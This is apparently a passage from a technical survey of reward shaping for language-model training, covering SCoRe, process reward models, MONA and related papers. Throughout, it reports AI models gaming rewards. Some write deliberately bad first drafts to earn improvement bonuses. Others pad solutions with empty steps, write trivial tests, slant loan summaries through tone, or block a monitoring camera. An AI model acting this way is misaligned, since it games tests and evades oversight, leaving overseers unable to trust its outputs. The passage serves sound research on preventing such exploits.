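With α = 2, the chance of a successful repair has to exceed two thirds. Kumar and colleagues used α = 10 for both mathematics and programming. A repaired answer then earns 11 and two right answers still earn 2, which lowers the threshold to 2/11, or about 18%. The model they trained repaired only 14.5% of its wrong answers on MATH, but it had been trying to get those answers right. A model that already had the right answer and deliberately gave a wrong one would presumably repair it much more often.

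A deliberate mistake of this kind is positioning. Kumar and colleagues describe their bonus as reward shaping, and it resembles potential-based shaping with α times the score of the latest answer as the potential. The potential is 0 before the model has written anything, so potential-based shaping would give a first answer that scores r₁ a reward of αr₁. SCoRe omits this reward, so nothing cancels the −αr₁ in the second step.

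Adding the missing reward term brings the total to r₁ + (1 + α)r₂. A right first answer now always adds 1, so the model gains no reward by getting it wrong. The full potential form also requires the potential to return to zero at the end of an episode. To meet this requirement, the designer must subtract the final αr₂, which makes the total r₁ + r₂, the same as with no bonus.

| First answer, then second answer | Bonus on the second answer only | Bonus on both answers | Full potential form |
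|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, wrong | −1 | 1 | 1 |

(The table uses α = 2.)

The full potential form leaves the best policies unchanged, but the designers wanted to change them. Without a bonus, a model can do no better on the training problems than write a good answer and copy it, which is the habit the designers were trying to prevent. A bonus on both answers makes the second answer matter more, but copying out a right answer still earns more than repairing a wrong one. Any reward that makes the repair earn more also gives a model that is good enough at repairs a reason to start with a mistake.

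### Why SCoRe's first answers improved

On MATH, SCoRe raised first-attempt accuracy from 52.6% to 60.0% and second-attempt accuracy from 41.4% to 64.4%. After training, the model corrected 29 wrong answers on its second attempt and changed 7 correct answers to wrong ones.

Kumar and colleagues also ran the second stage without the bonus. That model scored 60.0% on its first answers and 62.6% on its second, so the bonus added 1.8 points to the second score and didn't change the first. There could still be a few deliberate mistakes among the first answers if an equal number of others improved, but the results contain no evidence of them.

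On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, SCoRe's first-attempt accuracy was 52.4%, slightly lower than the original model's 53.7%. The difference is two problems, too few to mean much. Second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

An agent that maximises its return would still have a large incentive to get its first answer wrong. At SCoRe's accuracy on MATH, the rewards for an exchange average −9 × 0.600 + 11 × 0.644, or about 1.7. A model that got every first answer wrong and still reached 64.4% on the second would average 7.1.

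The appendix contains the likely explanation. Kumar and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so training adjusts each answer according to the reward for that answer alone. A diagram in the conference version, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), spells this out: the first answer is strengthened or weakened only by its own correctness, and the bonus applies only to the second. A wrong first answer therefore gets no credit for the bonus that follows it. Knox and Stone's robots avoided circling for praise in the same way, by ignoring future feedback. (The setting covers one exchange at a time, and not mistakes that a model might plant to influence later rounds of training.)

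With a discount factor of 0, subtracting the first score also has almost no effect. The first score is fixed by the time the model writes its second answer, so a right second answer earns 1 + α more than a wrong one whether or not the first score is subtracted. Averaged over many samples, the updates are the same as if the reward for a correct second answer were multiplied by 11 and the first score left out. The bonus probably helped because it gave revision more weight relative to the first answer and to the penalty for drifting.

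Kumar and colleagues did try passing some credit back, with a discount factor of 0.8 and α = 1, and the model collapsed into repeating itself. That run couldn't have revealed deliberate failure, because the first answer's total credit was

r₁ + 0.8 × (r₂ + r₂ − r₁) = 0.2r₁ + 1.6r₂

and a right first answer still added to it. With α = 10, the same sum would be −7r₁ + 8.8r₂, which rewards failing heavily. They don't report a run with that combination.

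The conference version extends the method to three attempts, with a bonus for each improvement on the previous attempt. The two bonuses add up to α(r₃ − r₁), so a model that maximises return would gain nothing by spoiling its middle answer but would still gain by spoiling its first. A small open model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), went through this training with credit kept separate as before. Its accuracy on MATH rose from about 17% on every attempt to 23.0% on the first and 24.0% on the second and third.

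### Small models that lowered their first score

Later researchers gave the whole exchange a single reward and credited it to both answers. Based on the arithmetic, we would expect models to exploit the reward in this setup, and two teams have reported models that made their first answers worse to earn a reward for improving.

In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write short Python programs. They began with SCoRe's first stage, which penalizes a model when its first answers depart from those it gave before training, but training broke down and the reward fell to zero. The small models hardly ever changed their answers between attempts. When one model's second answer was wrong, it was nearly the same program as the first 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The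 penalty on changing the first answer therefore also kept the second from improving. When the researchers first taught that model to write two different programs, the same penalty no longer caused a breakdown.

They replaced both stages with one reward for the pair of answers:

w × r₁ + (r₂ − r₁)

Each score is the share of tests the program passes, and w sets how much the first answer counts. With w = 0, the reward is only the difference between the two scores. Cho and colleagues report that training with this reward increased the difference, "often by deliberately decreasing" the first score. With w = 1, the first score cancels out, and the model didn't learn to correct itself.

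The final weight, w = 0.5, makes the reward r₂ − 0.5r₁, so a higher first score still lowers the reward. Two right answers earn 0.5, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1. A model with a better than even chance of correcting a wrong answer would therefore get more reward on average by answering wrongly first.

The trained models didn't behave that way. On a set of 500 programming problems, the model that had mostly repeated itself scored 45.0% on its first answers and 54.2% on its second. A comparison model trained only on second answers scored 46.4% and then 48.6%. The first model's initial answers were 1.4 points worse than the comparison, but those of the other two small models were better than the comparison by about 12 and 41 points.

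The starting point may explain this. A model that copies its first answer has r₁ = r₂ and earns half its score, so at first it gains most by writing better programs. The trained model also repaired only about a fifth of its wrong first answers, and it would have had to repair half of them for failing first to be worthwhile. A model better at repairs might reach that threshold with the same reward.

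### Charts drawn badly the first time

The clearest case comes from models that copy charts. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code that redraws a chart from a picture. The model then sees the chart its code produced, or the error message if the code didn't run, and writes a second version. Existing models improved mainly by getting broken code to run. When the first version already ran, even a 235-billion-parameter model made the chart slightly worse on average.

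Tang and colleagues compared several rewards, all based on how closely the redrawn chart matches the original in type, layout, text and colour. In one group of runs, both versions shared a single reward for the exchange. The bonus was a flat 0.1 whenever the second version scored higher than the first, on a scale where a perfect chart scores about 1. The table gives the scores out of 100.

| Reward for the exchange | First code that ran | First score | Second score | Charts improved | Code repeated |
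|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second score | 91.8% | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Second score, plus the bonus | 64.5% | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| Second score, plus the bonus and half the first score | 96.5% | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |

With the bonus, more than a third of the first programs didn't run, and the first score fell by 15 points. The second score hardly changed. Tang and colleagues describe the model as "intentionally producing extremely poor first-turn outputs". Their evidence is the scores, which can't show whether the model reasoned about the bonus. But the first two rows differ only in the bonus, so the bonus made bad first drafts worth writing, which is enough for this to count as positioning.

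The first score didn't add to the reward in the second row, so a bad first draft carried no penalty. A flat bonus is the same for small and large improvements, so the model didn't need to write a very bad first draft, though doing so was the surest way to leave room for improvement. A flat bonus also has no matching penalty when the score falls. If Tang and colleagues had trained the model over many drafts, it could have alternated between bad and good ones and collected 0.1 for each improvement, like the circling bicycle.

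Adding half the first score to the reward stopped the bad first drafts, but the model could still gain by making mistakes and then fixing them. A mistake that lowers the first score by 0.05 reduces the reward by 0.025, and fixing it adds 0.1. The best policy under this reward is to make a small, easily fixed mistake in every first draft, such as a slightly wrong colour. The model didn't learn that policy in training, and it went back to repeating its code more than half the time.

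Separating the two drafts worked better. In the first stage of their final method, Tang and colleagues have the model write one first draft and eight revisions of it, and train only on the revisions. Because the first draft isn't trained on, the model can't gain reward by making it worse. After this stage, the model improved 14.4% of the charts and made 8.4% worse. A second stage trains the model on both drafts, using only the second draft's score and no bonus. The resulting model scored 83.7 on its first draft and 86.0 on its second, the best final score of any strategy they compared. When they put the bonus and half the first score back into the second stage, the model repeated its code 81.1% of the time and its second score was slightly lower than its first.

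### Teaching revision without the bonus

Other developers do not reward improvement at all. Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, give the model between one and five attempts at each mathematics problem, tell it when an answer is wrong, and end the exchange as soon as it gives a right one. The model earns 1 if any answer is right, and loses 0.5 if all are wrong but the last is in the correct format. It therefore gains nothing by repeating a wrong answer, and has no chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

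A right answer on the third attempt earns the same reward of 1 as a right answer on the first, so failing first neither raises the reward nor, if the model is certain to get a later attempt right, lowers it. The model therefore has little reason to be careful while it has attempts to spare. In practice, its first answers didn't get worse. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way averaged 45.6% over five mathematics tests with one attempt and 52.5% with two. After ordinary training on single answers, the same model averaged 42.3% with one attempt and 43.2% with two. The drawback is that someone has to check each answer when the model is in use, whereas SCoRe's model has to judge for itself whether to revise.

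*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to alternate between solving a problem and checking its solution until it judges a solution correct. One version of the reward depends only on the last solution. Another gives each solution 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and each check 1 if its verdict is accurate and −1 if it isn't.

The second version would be hard to exploit even for a model that added up all its rewards. A wrong solution followed by an accurate check earns −1 + 1 = 0, and the model still has to solve the problem. A correct solution with an accurate check brings the total to 2, however many failed rounds come before it. Similarly, the office robot gained nothing by spilling a puddle and cleaning it up when the reward for cleaning equalled the penalty for spilling.

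*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (August 2026) removes the bonus by comparing continuations. The model sees a solution that starts well and then contains a wrong step. Training raises the probability of a continuation that corrects the step, relative to one that carries the error forward. Both continuations follow the same wrong step, so the model learns how to respond to a mistake without being rewarded for making one.

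## Language models that lengthen their reasoning to collect step scores

A model rewarded for improving on its first answer can collect that reward only as often as it is allowed to answer. Some training methods instead reward each step of the model's reasoning, and the model decides how many steps to write.

Developers reward individual steps because a single reward for the final answer doesn't show which part of a long solution went wrong. They train a second model, called a *process reward model*, to estimate how likely each step is to be correct, given the question and the steps before it. Each step then gets its own score, usually between 0 and 1, in addition to the reward for a right answer.

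*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested a reward that combined step scores with a bonus for correct answers on mathematics problems. A solution earned the sum of its step scores, plus 5 if the answer was right, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If every step scored 0.9, each extra step would add 0.9 to the reward before the penalty.

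| Solution | Step scores | Answer reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, right answer | 4.5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 20 steps, right answer | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| 20 steps, wrong answer | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The 15 extra steps add 13.5 in step scores, nearly three times the reward for a right answer, so a long wrong solution earns almost twice as much as a short right one. Delaying the answer to collect more step scores is therefore positioning.

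The training labels may have made empty steps look good. Gao and colleagues had a larger model continue each partial solution eight times and labelled the latest step correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A step such as "now solve the problem" doesn't prevent a right answer, so it would usually pass this test.

### Solutions made of single words

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, for five passes through a set of mathematics questions. Before training, it solved 24.9% of the problems in the MATH test set. Training with only the reward for right answers raised this to 30.6%. When they added the step scores, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first pass and dropped further later.

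In one example, the trained model was asked for the tenth term of a sequence beginning 1, 3, 9, 15. Its first steps were "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps consisted of an emoji or a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole solution scored 146.42.

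The process reward model scored the first few steps too high, but it correctly gave the later ones low scores. Those later steps still increased the total reward, because even a score of 0.12 adds to the sum. A more accurate reward model would therefore have reduced the problem but not removed it, unless it gave useless steps a score of exactly zero.

Rescaling the step scores to a standard range only delayed the drop in accuracy, which was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five, so a team that stopped early would have seen little sign of the problem. Gao and colleagues also examined two common remedies for long answers, a fixed penalty per step and an adjustment for length, by comparing correct solutions with padded copies. Under either remedy, the padded copy could still score higher. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, for example, every empty step that scores 0.9 still adds 0.4 to the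 total.

### Clip and Delta

Their first repair, Clip, subtracts a threshold η (eta) from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward for a step = min(score − η, 0)

With a threshold of 0.9, the step "Solve" earns zero, and the step "nothing", which scored 0.13, loses 0.77. Filler steps can therefore no longer raise the total, and low-scoring ones reduce it.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reward that can't be positive, the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct. If each step has a probability of 0.9, five steps total −0.53 and 20 steps total −2.11. Rewards of this kind favor shorter reasoning instead, because a model can reduce its total penalty by leaving out steps, even ones it needs.

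The second repair, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step earns nothing, because the check on the answer already covers it, and the one before it keeps its full score. For four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the rewards add up to

(0.9 − 0.8) + (0.8 − 0.7) + 0.7 + 0 = 0.9

The middle scores cancel by telescoping, as they do in potential-based shaping, and only the first remains. If the model inserted 16 more steps after the first, the total would still be 0.9.

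Delta lacks the shaping theorem's guarantee, however, because the rewards from any step onward add up to that step's own score. They can therefore change which step looks best, as in the 2015 method for converting advice into potentials.

The effect is small here. Suppose the model can write either a vague step that scores 0.98 or a useful calculation that scores 0.60. A right answer is worth 5, so the vague step's extra 0.38 yields more reward overall only if the calculation would raise the chance of a right answer by less than 7.6 percentage points. Step scores lie between 0 and 1, so a higher score can never outweigh a drop of more than 20 percentage points in that chance.

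| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and step scores | 11.2% |
| Right answers and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Right answers and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Right answers and step scores with both | 31.4% |

The repairs removed the damage, but the step scores then improved on the answer reward alone by less than one point. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The repaired step scores helped on almost every measure, though the strongest model had little room to improve and its accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 83.4%.

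### Counting only the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attributed the problem to developers' practice of adding up step scores during training. When developers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they usually judge each solution by its lowest step score instead, since one bad step can ruin a proof.

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on human judgements of individual steps. It could give negative scores, so an extra step didn't always raise the total. Training a language model on the sum of the scores still failed. In one example, the language model wrote three steps of planning, which scored well, and six steps of solution, some of them wrong. Training made the planning more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, so the language model learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed after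 25 updates, and by update 80 the language model averaged about 30% across five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training.

The PURE method sets the return of a solution to its lowest step score, so a solution with five steps scored 0.9 and one with 20 steps scored 0.9 both earn 0.9. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score as its return, and later steps receive zero.

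To fit this into existing training programs, they multiply each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), where the weights add up to 1 and T is small, so low scores get nearly all the weight. With their setting of T = 0.1, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give a weighted sum of about 0.202.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average over five tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Right answers only | 48.3% |
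| Lowest step score only | 49.3% |
| Lowest step score, plus right answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

With step scores, the model needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the accuracy it achieved with the answer reward. The last row overstates the combination's advantage, because nearly all of the gain comes from one test, AMC23, where that model scored 82.5% and the two above it scored 60.0%. On the other four tests, all three trained models averaged between 45% and 46%. The two other models that Cheng and colleagues trained also did best with the combination, by 2 to 3 points.

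Taking the minimum step score as the return stops padding, but another step can then never raise the return and may lower it. In every run that used only step scores, the model eventually exploited this. In the run shown, after about 270 updates, it began replying with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The process reward model evaluates text from left to right and cannot detect that no solution will follow, so it gave these replies high scores. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this.

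Two other failures came from different parts of the training. One version compared step scores with an average from other solutions in a way that penalised solutions with more steps, and the model learned to write everything as one very long step. In another run, with the step scores doubled, some long, repetitive solutions earned the answer reward because they ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the answer reward from repetitive solutions, but the model began repeating itself in ways their detector missed.

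Limiting the total score can't correct a scorer that gives high marks to bad reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained models on step scores alone and found that the models reached nearly perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated. It attributes 43% of the gain in reward to changes in style.

### Bonuses that language models write

Language models can also write the reward program. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs that gave bonuses to agents in small grid worlds. In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One program gave the agent a bonus of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles, reaching the goal only about 5% of the time.

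To avoid this, the researchers let the language model's programs keep a record during each episode, so a program could reward picking up the key only once. After a short trial run, an automatic check also flagged high rewards combined with few successes, and the language model then rewrote the program. On the key-and-door task, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without bonuses, 58.3% with the first version of the program, 97.6% after up to three rewrites, and 100% with bonuses written by people.

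Much of that improvement may have come from better instructions. The language model saw a list of common mistakes only when rewriting. When the researchers included such a list from the start, rewrites did not differ significantly from first versions for any of three language models on either of two tasks, after correction for multiple tests. The warning could also do harm. In a small test on another task, success rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers switched off the check for exploited rewards.

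A one-time bonus can also reward reasoning steps. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an automated search to find reward programs. One of the best gave 3 points if the model's thinking had at least three lines, and nothing extra for more lines. The trained model wrote 6.1 lines on average, with 6.5 for right answers and 5.5 for wrong ones. The right answers also had a larger share of lines with arithmetic. This is evidence against simple padding, though the audit doesn't rule out subtler tricks.

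Other designers try to detect and penalise padding. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often repeat early steps known to earn partial credit. Its step scorer flags this repetition and deducts 0.3 if the final answer is wrong. The penalty's effectiveness depends on how well the scorer recognises repetition, which was the weak point in Cheng and colleagues' last experiment.

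*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar problem with agents that use websites. When each step earned a separate reward, an agent kept filling in form fields and never submitted the form. Rewarding steps only after a successful submission fixes this, but an untrained agent that never succeeds then gets no reward to learn from. As a compromise, the paper recommends rewarding progress that a program can verify from the state of the website, and withholding minor bonuses, such as those for efficiency, until the agent reaches the goal.

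### Scores used as potentials

The alternative is to let a language model score states and reward the change in the score. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* checks the shaping theorem for such scores by calculating the best policy in a three-state problem. The best policy was the same under four potentials, including a deliberately bad one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the main reward.

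Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested the idea on simulated robot arms. They had a small model that can interpret images compare pairs of pictures and choose the one closer to the goal, then turned these choices into a score for each picture. Adding such scores directly to the reward worsened learning in three of the five main tasks. Using the scores as potentials helped the robots learn faster than with the main reward alone in all five. In a separate test with 20 runs per setting, the robots still learned to open a door even when every comparison was wrong.

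*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a score of the model's reasoning quality as the potential. The rewards telescope to the score of the finished response, so the steps in between don't need scores, and padding increases the total reward only if it raises that final score. The last potential isn't zero and depends on what the model wrote, so the model could still learn to give an answer that scores well over one that is more likely to be right, although the appendix presents the method as a way to keep the best policy unchanged.

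### Coding agents and measured progress

Coding agents can work for hundreds of steps before anyone knows whether they have succeeded, so rewards for partial progress are especially useful. Tests can often measure that progress without a language model's judgement.

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewards changes in a potential with two parts. One is the share of relevant files the agent has seen, counting each file only once. The other is the share of failing tests the agent has fixed, minus a penalty for breaking tests that used to pass. If the agent breaks 10% of those passing tests, the second part falls by 0.15, then rises by 0.15 when the agent repairs them, so the agent gains nothing overall.

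After training with this reward, an open model solved 63.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, in an average of 82 turns. When trained the same way without the reward for progress, it solved 59.4% in 116 turns. A rival method that used a language model's scores reached 60.5% in 117 turns.

For agents that write a whole program from scratch, Cui and colleagues base each step's reward on the change in the number of passing tests. A step can earn at most 3 tests' worth of reward and lose at most 6. With these limits, the penalty for breaking tests no longer always cancels the reward for repairing them. An agent that breaks 30 tests in one step and repairs them three at a time loses 6 and gains 30.

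The training rule keeps agents from gaining by this, because it passes back only a fifth of later rewards to an earlier step, reduced by a further 10% for each step in between. The step that breaks the tests gets −6 plus at most 0.2 × 9 × 3 = 5.4 from later steps, so its total credit is still negative. If the rule passed back a quarter, later steps could add up to 6.75, and breaking the tests could earn positive credit. The trained agents showed no sign of stretching out their work, and on one set of tasks they took 90 turns on average, compared with 124 for agents trained only on the final result.

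In *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) deliberately keep the last potential, so an agent earns 1 for passing a task plus a quarter of its final progress, which runs from 0 to 1, whatever route it takes. Progress on a stage counts only as far as the agent has completed the stages it depends on. A task enters the training set only if 14 attempts to cheat on it all score zero.

They keep the last potential because agents often fail at first. The training method compares eight attempts at the same task, and if all eight fail and earn zero, the agent learns nothing from them. With a 5% chance of success on each attempt, that happens 66% of the time. Rewarding final progress gives a near miss a higher score than an attempt that got nowhere.

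The drawback is that the reward can favor safe partial progress over a strategy that sometimes passes, even though a passing attempt always earns more than a failing one. A strategy that always gets 90% of the way and never passes earns 0.225 on average, while one that passes 15% of the time and otherwise makes no progress earns 0.1875. Hu and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model still improved at finishing tasks. It solved 28% of a set of difficult computing and mathematics tasks at least once in five attempts, a 65% relative increase over the untrained version.

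*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) rewards only actions that lead up to a completed milestone, with the largest reward for the last action before it. Actions after the final milestone earn nothing. But if training added up the rewards, a slow approach to a milestone would earn more than a quick one. If the reward shrank by 10% with each step back from the milestone, 20 actions would earn a total of 8.8 times the milestone reward, and 5 actions would earn 4.1 times.

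### Step scores in current training

Most published training methods for reasoning models now base rewards mainly on the final answer. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model released in 2025, listed process reward models among their failed attempts. *SHAPE* (2026) attributes the problems with these models to the cost of labelling steps and to reward hacking, and describes a shift towards rule-based step rewards. Cui and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that coding agents trained with automatic checks typically receive a reward only for the final result. The largest AI companies publish few details of their training, so they may use step scores more than the open literature suggests.

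When researchers do reward individual steps, they increasingly reward the change each step makes. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that rewards each step for the difference it makes to correctness, so a step that changes nothing gets no reward by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls process reward models a direct application of potential-based shaping, with the same guarantee that the best policy stays the same. This is true only if training rewards the change in the score and sets the last potential to zero. The models that filled their solutions with single words were rewarded with the score itself rather than the change in it.

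## Crediting each action only with its own reward

An agent learns to position itself for later rewards only if the learning rule credits its early actions with those rewards. Kumar and colleagues prevented this by setting the discount factor to 0, as Knox and Stone had done for some of their robots. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a general safety method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

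The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high return from an undesired plan that needs at least two steps, neither of which would be enough alone. In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is a number that an overseer, a person or another model, gives the action straight away, based on how useful the overseer expects the action to be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

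### Tests that are easy to pass

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solves small programming problems in two steps. It first writes ten tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should give, and then it writes the program. Another copy of the model rates the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program's score is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character of code. The test rating counts a tenth as much as the program's score.

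Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both get a rating of 1, and the model's program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Leaving out the length penalty, the credit for writing the tests is:

| Tests | Rating, weighted | Program's score | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

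Ordinary training therefore favours trivial tests. Writing them has the same structure as positioning. Under MONA, the model has no reason to prefer them.

Farquhar and colleagues trained the model on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the program's score also counted towards the tests. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution.

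After 300 to 400 training steps, both methods produced better programs, but the ordinary model was already writing narrower tests. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word in a text, the ordinary model's test inputs were all single words or empty, while the MONA model also tried whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary model had to write a program that sorts a list of numbers. It wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. Sorting the list would have taken eight more characters and reduced the reward by 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary model usually repeated one test and wrote a program that always returned the same value.

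The ordinary models earned more of the reward they trained on, but their programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA models earned less reward but wrote better programs. They also sometimes tried easy tests, but training didn't reinforce this.

This result depends partly on the model's initial behaviour, because MONA's reward doesn't favour broad tests over narrow ones. In early versions of the task, the untrained model rarely tried to exploit the reward, and both methods led to safe behaviour. MONA also can't prevent an exploit that fits into a single step. For example, both methods will reward the model for writing a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output.

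### Whose forecast the approval contains

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and that thing can affect what training maximises. MONA's training objective excludes later rewards, so later states and rewards can't affect it. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current step, for instance by making an action look more useful than it is.

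The MONA paper also shows that approval can fully replace planning. If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, MONA's formula becomes the Bellman equation, and the agent learns the best policy for the original reward. If that reward is faulty, this policy will exploit it, even though the agent is trained to optimize only one step ahead. Short-sighted training is therefore safe only if the overseer's approval leaves out the value of exploits.

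A second experiment shows how later rewards can still influence an action through the approval it receives. Gemini summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicts the right decision, while the applicant's finances predict it 70% of the time. The reward is 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

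Models trained the ordinary way exceeded this limit. Their summaries almost never mentioned nationality, but they described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the model based its decision on the tone. Models trained with MONA stayed at about 0.4.

The researchers then gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward for that copy's decision as the approval. The exploit came back, because a slanted summary led the frozen copy to the decision that earned more. Training still credited each action only with its own reward, but the approval now passed the reward for the later decision back to the summary.

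Farquhar and colleagues rank types of approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest type, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after the agent's action. In a less restrictive type, the overseer judges how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. Asking a prediction market is riskier, because traders might notice a hidden code in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward. If the overseer waits for the real outcome and passes back the reward, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

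### The cost of looking one step ahead

In the third experiment, an agent on a 4-by-4 grid earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can earn twice as much by blocking the camera with one box before pushing in the other.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released results for this task, agents with ordinary training exploited the camera 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. Agents trained with MONA never exploited the camera and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The MONA agents' approval came from the value function of a policy that always pushes in exactly one box, so the designers needed to know the right behaviour in advance.

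Farquhar and colleagues found that, without any approval, an agent trained to look one step ahead couldn't solve the task. Training it to look further ahead let it solve the task, but looking too far ahead brought back the exploit. With noisy approval, there was still a middle range where the agent did well without cheating, and this range was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes. In practice, designers won't know how many steps an exploit takes if they haven't found it yet.

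Heath replaced the perfect approval with approval learned from examples, scoring each action by the predicted chance of intended behaviour minus the predicted chance of cheating. The best agent never exploited the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. The absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat.

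MONA also rules out good plans that no overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues' example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA to train the systems of the time, because developers could still find and patch most exploits. They wanted the method to be ready for systems whose exploits people can't detect.

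### Selection among short-sighted learners

A process that selects among learners may respond to later rewards even if each learner ignores them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Learner's previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
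|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should therefore always defect and average −0.5 per round, even though always cooperating would average 0. Cooperation is the warning sign in this test because it means the learner is giving up reward now for more later.

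Learners trained alone with a simple method almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts the learning rates. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated.

Each learner's own updates still favoured defecting. But the outer loop compared rewards across learners, and a habitual cooperator earns 0 while a habitual defector earns −0.5. A large population is more likely to contain a habitual cooperator, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it. This happened even when the outer loop compared rewards from a single round, because a learner that cooperates now usually cooperated in the previous round.

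Q-learning sometimes failed the test even without an outer loop. With a discount factor of 0, it kept cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. It rarely changed its move, so it mostly compared cooperating after cooperation, which earned 0, with defecting after defection, which earned −0.5. The researchers had set up the start to make this possible, with a cooperative previous move and one bad memory of defecting. Without such a start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The failures show that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee passing the test when the learner can't observe how its past actions have changed its situation.

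Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to another copy of the environment after every step, so a different learner benefits from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation almost to the level without an outer loop and prevented the failures in Q-learning. But with only ten learners and selection after every round, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

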